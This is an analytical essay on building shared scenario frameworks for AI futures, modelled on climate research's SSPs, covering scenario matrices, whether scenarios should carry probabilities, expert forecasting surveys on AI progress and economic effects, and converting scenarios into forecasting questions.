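AI researchers could share a scenario framework, but nobody seems to have published one, and a direct copy of the climate version would fail in several places. The reason to try is that current results can't be compared. In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic model, the American economy grows by 15.4 percent in the year to early 2030. A RAND model covering 2025 to 2045 compares an "Agent World", where AGI may emerge, with a "Tool World" of narrow systems that help people work. Its results suggest that the economy could grow 3.8 percentage points faster if it embraces AI agents. The gap between the two results could come from the teams' assumptions about AI, their assumptions about firms and workers, or the models themselves. If both teams used the same scenarios, any remaining gap would come from the models.

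Shared scenario names help only if reports define them the same way. The appliedAI Institute in Germany has a 36-month projection called "Plateau". The Centre for Future Generations also has a storyline called "Plateau", but in one of its endings a last huge training run succeeds. The OECD's and the British government's lowest trajectories also assume different levels of AI capability. An official who reads about a "plateau" in two documents has to check how each one defines it. With common definitions, someone who disagrees with a scenario can point to the value they would change.

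Common scenarios also link different areas of climate research. The IPCC divides its assessments among three working groups, on the physical climate, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. In its latest full assessment, the IPCC (2023) calls scenarios a key mechanism for linking the three. An AI equivalent would let specialists in hacking, employment and elections use the same scenario for 2030.

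### How far sharing has gone

The Government Office for Science wants its five futures to be a "shared baseline" for the whole British government. It encourages departments to write more detailed versions for their own areas, much as climate researchers extend the SSPs. So far the framework is a standard for only one government.

The OECD's four trajectories are the closest thing to an international set of scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues describe them as a baseline and thank the delegations of nine countries for comments, including Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. The nine do not include the United States or China, whose companies develop almost all leading models. The trajectories cover only what AI can do, so two ministries that adopt them can still assume very different societies.

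Researchers outside government have an informal forum, the AI Scenarios Network, a study group founded by Convergence Analysis. Members from several civil society organisations met regularly to share ideas and criticise each other's scenarios, but the network does not set a standard. The Centre for Future Generations took part, but says its own approach may not suit other studies. Similarly, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, uses scenarios with a committee on jobs and the economy to give people from different backgrounds "a shared, concrete future" to discuss.

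As of December 2026 there seems to be no published proposal for SSP-style pathways for AI. The closest is a preprint, *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (2024), which argues for combining scenarios of how AI develops with scenarios of the world it develops in. Its example is atomic technology, whose effects depended heavily on when and where it emerged. Physicists discovered nuclear fission months before the Second World War, and a discovery in the calmer 1920s might have led to power stations before bombs. In a 2024 commentary, which the Stockholm Environment Institute summarises, Carlsen and colleagues instead argue for including AI in the SSPs, so that climate studies take account of it.

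People who cite climate research as a model for AI often mean its shared assessments of evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded from the climate example that a common, science-based picture of reality is an important first step toward collective action. The United Nations has since set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Its preliminary report of July 2026 offers governments a "shared evidence base", and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. Agreeing on what AI can do today would make common scenarios easier to write, but it would not settle what AI will be like in 2030.

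### An illustrative matrix for AI

The matrix below illustrates how the climate design could apply to AI. Nobody has adopted it. Its columns are societies, and its rows are the OECD's four capability trajectories.

The SSPs classify societies by two difficulties, and an AI version could do the same. The first would be the difficulty of controlling AI, or how hard it would be for a society to keep AI doing what people intend and out of the wrong hands. This depends on things like the skill of regulators, rivalry between countries, and the number of organisations with powerful models. The second would be the difficulty of social adaptation, which depends on how many people do work exposed to AI, how much they lose when a job ends, and how well schools, employers and the tax system respond. Neither would include how capable AI is, because the rows of the framework already represent that.

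| Society | Control | Adaptation | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative and insured | Easier | Easier | Countries share test results; benefits and retraining protect workers |
| Cooperative and exposed | Easier | Harder | Countries share test results; workers bear most of the cost of change |
| Rivalrous and insured | Harder | Easier | Governments race; benefits and retraining protect workers |
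| Rivalrous and exposed | Harder | Harder | Governments race; workers bear most of the cost of change |

Four societies and four trajectories make 16 cells. AI policy packages would replace climate research's shared policy assumptions. There could be three packages, such as existing laws only, national safeguards, and a binding international agreement. That would make 48 scenarios, so most teams would run only a few.

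This layout sorts the six British drivers differently. Capability becomes the row. Access, adoption and global cooperation describe the society, and security and labour displacement become results. A safety agency could then ask whether mandatory testing prevents accidents.

One cell describes a rivalrous and exposed society in which AI progress continues and only existing laws apply. By 2030, AI completes many digital projects that would take a professional about a month, though it learns only partly on the job. The US and China each fund a national programme and share no test results. Firms adopt AI quickly because their competitors do, and they mostly use it to replace staff.

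The simplified equations of the Anthropic model can give rough numbers for part of this cell. The row sets the share of tasks that AI affects (0.3) and the gain on each (0.45), both from the substantial scenario, and the society sets the other inputs. The last column shows the same cell with an added policy that favours augmenting workers, perhaps through changes to payroll taxes.

| | Cooperative and insured | Rivalrous and exposed | Rivalrous and exposed, with the policy |
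|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Automation share | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, compared with no AI | +6% | +19% | +15% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +4% | +1% | +3% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59% | 51% | 54% |

The same AI makes the rivalrous and exposed society richer but raises its workers' pay less. The policy raises wages but reduces output somewhat. These approximations ignore unemployment and overstate output when AI does much of the work. For the extreme scenario, they give an output gain of about 41 percent, compared with 32 percent in the full model.

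The control half of the cell has no such equations. An AI that can work alone for the equivalent of a month can also work alone on a hacking campaign, and two governments that fear losing their lead have little reason to delay a release or report an accident. Nobody can reliably estimate how many incidents would result, so the cell has figures for wages but only a narrative for security.

### Where the analogy strains

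Radiative forcing suits the rows of the climate matrix because it is one number with a physical meaning. AI has no equivalent, and adding up the OECD's nine scales loses information that people need. For example, the "Digital-Only" variant of continued progress scores 30, but so would an AI that kept its vision and robot skills and lost a point each for memory, problem solving and social interaction.

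Training compute is a single number, but capability doesn't follow it directly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) finds that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. Capability trajectories described in words can still serve as rows, but two teams using the same row may be studying rather different AI. Climate researchers have begun to accept a milder version of this problem, since a row in their newest scenarios no longer fixes one exact forcing path.

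The SSPs leave out the damage that climate change does to society. Leaving out AI's effects on the society that builds it would be much harder to defend, even over a few years. In *GATE*, for example, investment and automation reinforce each other. A society that invests heavily in AI tends to move to a higher row, so an analyst can't freely combine any column with any row. This matters less for a country that imports its AI. Kenya's labour laws have little effect on how good the best models are, while American policy has a large effect.

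Some evidence suggests that society should still have its own axis. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveys what economists and AI experts expect for the American economy. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts lies between the capability scenarios, so most of the uncertainty would remain even if the level of AI were known. But that figure would be small whenever respondents thought the extreme scenario unlikely, however dramatic they expected its effects to be. If AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030, they would expect about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050.

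**Baselines without policy.** The SSP designers' rule of classifying a policy by its motive would be hard to apply to AI. A government that subsidises a chip factory may want jobs, weapons and better AI all at once. Governments are also among the main funders, customers and regulators of AI, so a world without AI policy would be very different from the real one.

The British scenarios avoid the problem by leaving out only British policy. In Take-Off, the American government controls access to the best systems, and Augmented Growth has international safety standards. This works for an official in London, but for an official in Washington, the reference scenario would already contain many of the decisions they wanted to test. A shared framework would probably need a package of policies fixed at a certain date, such as all AI laws in force on 1 January 2027, much like the SSP designers' minimal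 package of existing measures.

The SSPs cover a century, so they have time to diverge, while AI scenarios may cover only years. By 2100, average income in SSP5 is about seven times that in SSP3, a difference in growth of roughly 2.2 percentage points a year. Over four years, the same difference produces a gap of only about 9 percent, and population and education would hardly differ at all. Societal pathways to 2030 would therefore have to differ mainly in things that can change quickly, such as laws, alliances and how firms use AI. Pathways to 2045, RAND's horizon, would have more time to diverge.

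Short horizons also leave little time for slow work. A delay like the five years in the last round of climate modelling would use up the whole period to 2030. The Centre for Future Generations says that even one or two months can change projected AI trajectories substantially, and it spent eight months on its scenarios. The British set from 2023 came out in April 2025, and its replacement followed 14 months later. A shared AI framework would need frequent, numbered versions, which would weaken the comparability it is meant to provide, but its users would soon find out which assumptions were wrong.

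AI companies know things about their models that outsiders don't, whereas anyone can check the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. When the Centre set its starting value for automated AI research, it kept a 2024 figure even though newer models had come out. One of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, showed signs of doing better on the test, but no exact score was public. The UN panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. A shared framework could give developers a short list of standard figures to report, though they would often have commercial reasons to refuse.

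AI research could still use parts of the climate design. Common capability trajectories, a package of existing laws as of a set date, and a few societal drivers with agreed definitions all look feasible, and they would be enough to make the Anthropic and RAND results comparable. Full pathways with century-long numerical projections don't look feasible.

### Do shared scenarios narrow the imagination?

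Even a workable framework could do harm if everyone used it. In *Solving science conundrums in the climate-nature-equity polycrisis with integrated transformative scenarios* (May 2026), Pereira, Gibson and colleagues argue that the main climate frameworks often reproduce existing institutions and social structures. A scenario might, for example, eliminate fossil fuels while keeping the economic system that depends on them. They want more scenarios of futures that people would choose, written with Indigenous and marginalised groups, and they object that the science still comes largely from rich countries. Their co-authors include Keywan Riahi and Detlef van Vuuren, who helped to build the SSPs.

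*From fAIrplay to climate wars* (Pereira, Morrow and colleagues, 2021) cites the geographer Mike Hulme's worry that climate scenarios are too managerial and make the future look more knowable than it is. To address this, the researchers held a five-day workshop in May 2019 with 19 participants, three of them science fiction writers. At unpredictable moments, the facilitator gave the groups cards describing surprise events that they could work into their stories. The groups also marked the points where a different choice would have led somewhere else. The resulting storylines centred on social unrest, trust in institutions, and whether a technical fix makes people stop cutting emissions, all of which climate scenarios typically leave out. The pandemic, which began less than a year later, was the kind of disruption that the SSPs exclude.

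A shared set of AI scenarios could fix assumptions in the same way. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI to 2030. That is reasonable, but a common framework would build the assumption into every study that used it. The choice of axes would also favour some concerns over others. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines how narratives about AI risk constrain what governments do, including that of people who fear a catastrophe from AGI and push for alignment research and global containment. An axis for the difficulty of controlling AI would make that fear central to the framework, while discrimination by the software that employers already use to screen applicants would have no axis of its own.

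In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objected to the structure of the grid. Jedlička criticised scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI, with each step making the next more likely. Jedlička thinks these leave out feedback in the other direction, in which people notice what is happening, organise and resist. Their reactions could make the future branch, reverse or change abruptly. Expectations alone can be enough, as when customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a social upheaval set off by people's expectation of extremely powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists.

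If the rivalrous and exposed society learns in 2028 that AI will soon handle month-long projects, voters might elect a government that halts new data centres and taxes automation. The society would then move to a different column because of what it expected from its row, and the row might change too. A fixed cell can't represent this. The existing AI scenario sets have a similar gap, since none of them includes public opinion as a separate driver. Jedlička's mechanisms and historical parallels show that such a reaction is possible, but not how likely it is or when it would come.

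Defenders of shared frameworks can fairly reply that the SSPs are starting points, and that their designers allow a world to move from one corner to another. Researchers have also extended the SSPs, and ENN, an environmental news site, reports versions for individual countries, cities and sectors. Researchers could likewise extend an AI framework to cover public opposition, but, as with the SSPs, the extension would leave the core figures unchanged. Jedlička's point concerns a backlash that affects AI's progress, which would need a separate branch.

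Software can also search for futures that a workshop would miss. In one method, cross-impact balance analysis, experts judge how strongly each state of one driver favours or hinders each state of another, and software keeps the combinations in which every driver's state fits the rest. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) applies the method to Germany's energy transition, using an AI model to simulate the expert panel and adding random shocks to see which pathways hold up. A simulated panel costs little and is easy to run again, but a model trained on existing writing about the future may well produce the usual futures.

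Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, object that workshops produce only three to five narratives and reflect the biases of whoever attends. Their program takes a formal list of actors and possible events, and returns one scenario for every distinct outcome it can reach in a set number of events. One test started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs of countries could be at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. With at most five events, the program found eight outcomes. For each of the three wars that broke out among these countries by January 2026, one scenario ended in that war. However, the researchers wrote their model after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have helped. The program also can't use an event that nobody has listed.

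Carlsen (2024), in *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, notes that the vast majority of sustainability scenarios fit six archetypes, such as business as usual and regional competition. A method called Scenario Diversity Analysis can at least test whether the scenarios in a set differ, by calculating a distance between each pair. For the SSPs, the largest distance is 5.6, between SSP1 and SSP3, and the smallest is 2.2, between SSP2 and SSP4. SSP4, the "Inequality" pathway, therefore adds less variety than its corner position in the SSP framework suggests.

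A cruder version of the test works for the British futures. Adding up the differences between two futures on all six drivers gives a distance from 0 to 24. The closest pair, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, are 8 points apart, and the most distant, Slow Burn and Take-Off, are 17 apart, so none of the five is a near-duplicate of another. But the test covers only the drivers the Office chose. A future in which voters stopped AI development would get low scores for capability, adoption and job losses, so it would be close to Slow Burn.

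## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Most builders of AI scenarios decline to estimate how likely each future in a set is, and measuring how far apart the futures are does not show this. Climate researchers publicly debated the same choice in 2001, after the IPCC projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The top of its previous range had been only 3.5°C. The new range was based on the SRES scenarios, and the SRES team had refused to say which of them were more likely.

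### The climate dispute

Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, objected in *Nature* that May. A government deciding how much to spend on avoiding 5.8°C of warming needs to know whether the chance is one in ten or one in a thousand. If the specialists won't estimate it, Schneider argued, people who know less will.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the researchers behind the SRES scenarios, replied in the same journal in July. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but the twenty-first century will happen only once. Social factors also depend on each other, so an analyst can't draw values for each one separately. For example, low birth rates rarely go with high infant mortality. They feared that probabilities invented by experts would hide the uncertainty.

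Their point about repetition is the weakest, since people often give odds on single elections, and anyone can score a forecaster over many such events. The dependence between factors is a reason to estimate them jointly rather than abandon probabilities. The worry about invented odds is harder to answer.

Schneider's prediction came true almost at once. Also in July 2001, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated 35 SRES scenarios as equally likely, an assumption the SRES team had not made, and calculated a 90 percent chance that warming would fall between 1.7 and 4.9°C.

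Twenty years later, researchers led by Resources for the Future, a think tank in Washington, built a probabilistic alternative to the SSPs. They wanted to calculate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. That is an average over possible futures, and no one can take an average over five pathways without weights. Their Socioeconomic Projections consist of 10,000 possible paths for population, income and emissions, running to 2300:

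- For population, they extended a statistical model of the kind the United Nations uses, and a panel of demographers reviewed the results.
- For economic growth, they combined a statistical model of past growth with the judgement of ten experts, who gave a median and a range for several future dates.
- For emissions, another ten experts did the same, and also estimated how faster or slower growth would change their answers.

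The researchers first tested the growth and emissions experts by asking them for ranges for quantities whose true values were already known. If an expert gives ten 90 percent ranges, about nine should contain the true value. An expert who misses five is overconfident, and the researchers can give that expert less weight. This partly addresses the worry that the probabilities are invented, although doing well on questions about the recent past doesn't guarantee good judgement about 2300.

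The experts also had to predict climate policy, because emissions depend on it, whereas the SSPs leave new climate policy out. This makes the experts' projections useful for estimating damage in the world we are likely to get, but less useful than the SSPs to a government that wants to compare futures with and without its policy.

### What AI scenario builders decided

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to understand each future and the decisions that lead there, rather than focus on which one is most likely. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its work, in keeping with its view that calculation cannot remove deep uncertainty.

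Hobbs and colleagues think the evidence on AI progress can't rule out any of their four trajectories, from a stall to an acceleration, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly calls it plausible that progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030. But a 3 percent chance and a 60 percent chance can both be plausible, and a government would prepare for them very differently.

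Some scenario builders judge likelihood in words. The British Office expects AI capability to rise and a few companies to remain dominant. These expectations are forecasts, and they apply to all five of its futures. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* goes further, with a chapter on drivers and probabilities, and invites readers to comment on the probability assessments.

### Detail makes a story less likely

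One formal problem with putting a number on a scenario is that every added detail lowers the probability. The conjunction rule says that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI automates AI research by 2030. If it does, they see a 50 percent chance that the United States and China race for a decisive advantage. If both happen, they see an 80 percent chance that there is no treaty, and if all three happen, a 10 percent chance of a war. The chance of the whole story is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 1.2 percent.

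The same arithmetic applies to the nine yes-or-no parameters used by the Centre for Future Generations. Even if each one had a 90 percent chance of matching the story, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all nine matching would be only 39 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 13 percent.

People often judge a more detailed story to be more probable, because details make it easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

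They also tested professionals at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's event was strictly less likely, but it included a reason for the break in relations, and the group's typical estimate was about three times higher (0.47 percent against 0.14 percent).

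Scenarios are designed to be vivid. The invasion of Taiwan in "Hot War" makes an arms race easy to imagine, and may lead readers to overrate its likelihood. Probabilities therefore make more sense for broad classes of futures than for individual stories. Nobody believes that the Centre's 210 remaining combinations are equally likely, but if they were, the 24 that fit a contest between the United States and China would together have an 11 percent chance, and each exact combination less than half a percent. A table that put "11 percent" next to "Hot War" would mislead readers who took it as the probability of the story's war, dates and secret projects.

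### When the odds don't add up

The usual reason for wanting probabilities is to calculate the overall chance of some event E, such as a severe cyberattack. The formula is:

P(E) = P(S₁) × P(E given S₁) + P(S₂) × P(E given S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(E given Sₙ)

Suppose three scenarios, slow, moderate and rapid progress, have probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent, and the chance of a severe attack in each is 5, 10 and 40 percent respectively. The overall chance of an attack is then 0.015 + 0.05 + 0.08, or 14.5 percent. More than half of that comes from rapid progress, the least likely scenario.

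The sum is valid only if the scenarios exclude one another and cover every case. The Government Office for Science says that its five scenarios do neither. It expects the real future to contain elements of each, and thinks the world could move from one to another.

The formula can give the wrong answer when scenarios overlap or leave out possibilities. Suppose an official gives "Slow Burn" a 50 percent chance and "Open Frontier" 40 percent, and puts the chance of a severe attack at 30 percent in the first and 60 percent in the second. The formula gives 0.15 + 0.24, or 39 percent. But if there is a 15 percent chance that the world starts in one scenario and moves into the other, and attacks happen in 60 percent of those cases, the formula counts 9 percentage points twice. The two scenarios together then contribute 30 percent. They also cover only 75 percent of the possibilities, so the overall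 chance of a severe attack could be anywhere from 30 to 55 percent, depending on what happens in the other 25 percent.

Hobbs and colleagues likewise don't claim to cover every plausible future. For instance, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, which doesn't fit neatly under any one of their trajectories. The Centre left out futures with open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, but not because they were unlikely, so the probabilities of its ten endings would have to add up to less than 100%.

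Policy also complicates assigning probabilities. The British scenarios leave out British policy, so a probability for Take-Off would be its chance if Britain did nothing. That may be close to the real chance, since American and Chinese decisions matter more than British ones.

A simple way to fix overlaps and gaps between scenarios is to ask which one the world will resemble most, rather than whether each will come true. Every future then belongs to exactly one scenario, apart from ties.

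### An expert panel's figures for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute used this repair in the main attempt so far to put numbers on AI scenarios. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts. About 40 percent are computer scientists, 35 percent work on policy, 15 percent work in industry, and 10 percent are economists. The Institute also surveys superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public.

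In summer 2025 the panel considered three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews like those of a capable PhD student; few new ideas | Rapid advances alongside human assistants, but improvements, not revolutions | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those taking a person 8 hours | Almost all of those taking up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
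| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would release after normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

The descriptions concern what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if it is reliable and costs no more than a human professional.

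The average answers were 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid progress, which leaves 49 percent for moderate progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, and contrasted the 23 percent for rapid progress with predictions by heads of leading AI companies that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029.

The question had asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in 2030, which is a predicted share of votes, not a probability. An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance might expect 90 percent of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10 percent to choose "rapid" anyway if it doesn't. That expert could answer 26 percent, the average expected share (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 10 percent, the most likely single result, or 20 percent, if they misread the question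 as asking for a probability.

Readers objected, including in comments under the panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The Institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel's verdict, saying that the forecasts can't be scored unless someone decides in 2030 which description came closest. That is a fair reason, but the Institute could have asked for the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice. It did use that form for a question about a huge government programme to speed up AI, in its survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

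Critics also thought the slow description was too ambitious. Murphy and colleagues describe it as a plateau near current levels, yet it includes robots that load dishwashers. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2026 would still have to choose "slow", since it is the nearest option. Some respondents, though, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. So readers can't treat the 28 percent as the chance of a stall.

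### Later results

LEAP asked about the three scenarios again in February and March 2026, and the economic survey asked other people between October 2025 and February 2026. These are the median answers, in percent:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP: 231 experts | 24 | 50 | 20 |
| LEAP: 55 superforecasters | 26 | 54 | 15 |
| LEAP: 706 members of the public | 28 | 49 | 20 |
| Economic survey: 121 experts | 30 | 50 | 10 |
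| Economic survey: 38 superforecasters | 41 | 46 | 10 |
| Economic survey: 401 members of the public | 30 | 45 | 19 |

Medians, unlike averages, needn't add up to 100 percent. LEAP's 20 percent for rapid progress in 2026 is a median, so comparing it with the 2025 average of 23 percent doesn't show a fall.

The two surveys were both careful and came from the same institute, but their probabilities for rapid progress differ by a factor of two. More than half of the experts in the economic survey were economists, compared with 23 percent in LEAP, and economists tend to expect less from AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because the median economist also gave rapid progress 20 percent in LEAP and only 10 percent in the economic survey. The gap may also reflect that LEAP collected its answers later on average and recruited its economists differently.

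Experts also disagree with each other. The middle half of LEAP's experts gave rapid progress probabilities ranging from 10 to 30 percent. Across the questions in LEAP's first three surveys, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, up from 32 percent in 2025. Among people who answered both surveys, superforecasters raised their expectations about twice as much as experts did.

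One result from that survey is hard to reconcile with the scenario probabilities. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happened, the median expert thought there was a 25 percent chance it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly 20 percent by 2039. Yet a few months earlier, the median expert had also given 20 percent to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI competes with the best human minds and can surpass them.

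The experts may have been inconsistent, and they may also have thought that a world could resemble the rapid scenario more than the moderate one without fully matching it. Asking for the "best match" makes the probabilities add up to 100 percent, but each number is then no longer the probability that everything in the description happens. An official who reads "20 percent" beside a paragraph about prize-winning novels and robot plumbers will probably take it as the chance of all of it happening.

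### Weighing numbers against silence

Leaving out probabilities doesn't stop readers from using them. A reader who gives equal weight to the five British futures puts 40 percent on slower progress, 40 percent on continued progress and 20 percent on a take-off, because the set has two futures of the first kind, two of the second and one of the third. Doing the same with the four OECD trajectories puts 25 percent on acceleration. Neither team chose those weights. Schneider makes this argument, and it seems right to me for broad classes of futures.

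Scenarios without probabilities also make it hard to choose between responses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a global AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.08 percent chance if progress is slow and a 1 percent chance if it is rapid. An official needs to know how likely slow and rapid progress are to judge which figure deserves more attention.

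The case against probabilities is that they look more solid than they are. Sarma and colleagues list the usual weaknesses of expert surveys, including that wording affects the answers, participants may be unrepresentative, and respondents stay close to any figure they have just seen. The median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The way a question is asked can greatly affect estimates of small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

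Numbers also go out of date. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability, by METR's measure. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

These weaknesses are a much stronger argument against precise probabilities for detailed stories than against rough probabilities for broad classes of scenario. A reasonable practice would be to leave the stories without probabilities and publish dated probability ranges for a few levels of capability, along with the exact question put to forecasters and the spread of their answers. Scenario builders can use other people's forecasts, as Bengio and colleagues do when they combine the OECD's trajectories with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

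How precise the probabilities must be depends on the decision. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £1 billion and saves money only if progress is rapid. If it would save £20 billion in that case, it is worth funding when the chance of rapid progress is above 5 percent. Every median in the table above is higher than that, so the disagreement between the surveys doesn't affect the decision. If the scheme would save only £7 billion, the threshold is about 14 percent, and LEAP's experts would favour funding it but those in the economic survey would not.

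## How do scenarios feed forecasting questions and early warnings?

A government can use scenarios and forecasts together without first deciding how likely each scenario is. The events in a scenario can become forecasting questions, and the scenario itself can serve as the "if" in a conditional forecast. Comparing several scenarios also shows officials what to watch to notice early which one is unfolding.

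### Turning a story into questions

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes two futures for 2035, and the nonprofit worked with Metaculus to write forecasting questions about milestones in each. In "Tool AI", developers build powerful but controllable systems, often narrow ones, that assist people instead of acting on their own. In "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), technology spreads from the bottom up, and communities invest in resilience, such as solar panels and batteries that keep working when the power grid fails. The writers, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, chose these two futures because people often mention them but rarely work them out in practical detail. Foresight presents them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions.

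Most sentences in a scenario like this can't be scored as forecasts. In the Tool AI future, for example, public funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay citizens a dividend. To turn that into a forecasting question, someone has to add a date, a threshold and a source that will settle the answer. The question might be "Will any national government pay all its citizens a dividend from such a fund before 2031?"

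Job losses are another common theme. Metaculus' *Will employment in US knowledge-intensive sectors (NAICS 52 and 54) decline* (2025) is about whether employment in finance, insurance and professional services will fall by more than 1 percent in any single month before 2030. The estimate was 50 percent early on, with three forecasters, and later 6 percent, with 11. Neither estimate deserves much weight because so few people contributed.

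The question's wording also matters. Employment could fall by 0.5 percent every month for a year, eliminating almost 6 percent of these jobs, and the answer would still be no. A pandemic could make the answer yes even if AI had no effect. A question about the change over two years, relative to employment in other sectors, would match the scenario more closely.

The AI Pathways tournament has produced few results to judge so far. Foresight offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments, so the prize rewarded reasoning rather than accuracy. It ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open until 2030.

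Metaculus has done the same with a much darker story, *AI 2027*. In June 2025 it opened a series of questions on the story's claims about AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight (ChristianWilliams, *Forecast AI 2027*, 2025). This works well for a single storyline, because forecasters can think the whole story unlikely and still give high odds to parts of it. An earlier workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, confusingly also called AI Pathways, combined several scenarios with forecasts to look for the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

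Scenarios suggest far more questions than anyone has time to answer. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to choose among them. It interviewed experts to find events that would change their minds about AI risk, and arranged these in "conditional trees", where each question depends on the answer to the one before. The resulting questions were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, by the institute's measure of how much an answer should shift someone's beliefs.

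### Growth and jobs under three speeds of progress

The largest exercise in forecasting within scenarios is the Forecasting Research Institute's economic survey, which also asked respondents how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, and they took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited finished the survey. The economists who did were younger and more likely to be European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

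Each person forecast the American economy first with no assumption about AI, and then again assuming that each scenario had come true. These are the economists' median answers. Most come from the paper, but the 2050 participation rates by scenario come from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6 percent in early 2025.

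| | No assumption | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth a year, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Labour productivity growth a year, 2050 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

With no assumption about AI, the median economist expects GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year, both up to 2030 and in the late 2040s. Under rapid AI progress, the forecast rises to 3.3 percent up to 2030 and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. Growth of 3.5 percent doubles an economy in about 20 years. That would be high for a rich country, but the United States grew faster after the Second World War.

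These differences are small considering what the rapid scenario contains. In that scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and runs companies as a competent chief executive would, yet unemployment is one percentage point higher than under slow progress. The Anthropic model's extreme scenario has unemployment near 12 percent and growth of 15 percent in a single year. The economists mostly expected AI to spread slowly, and they also pointed to shortages of power and chips and to an ageing population.

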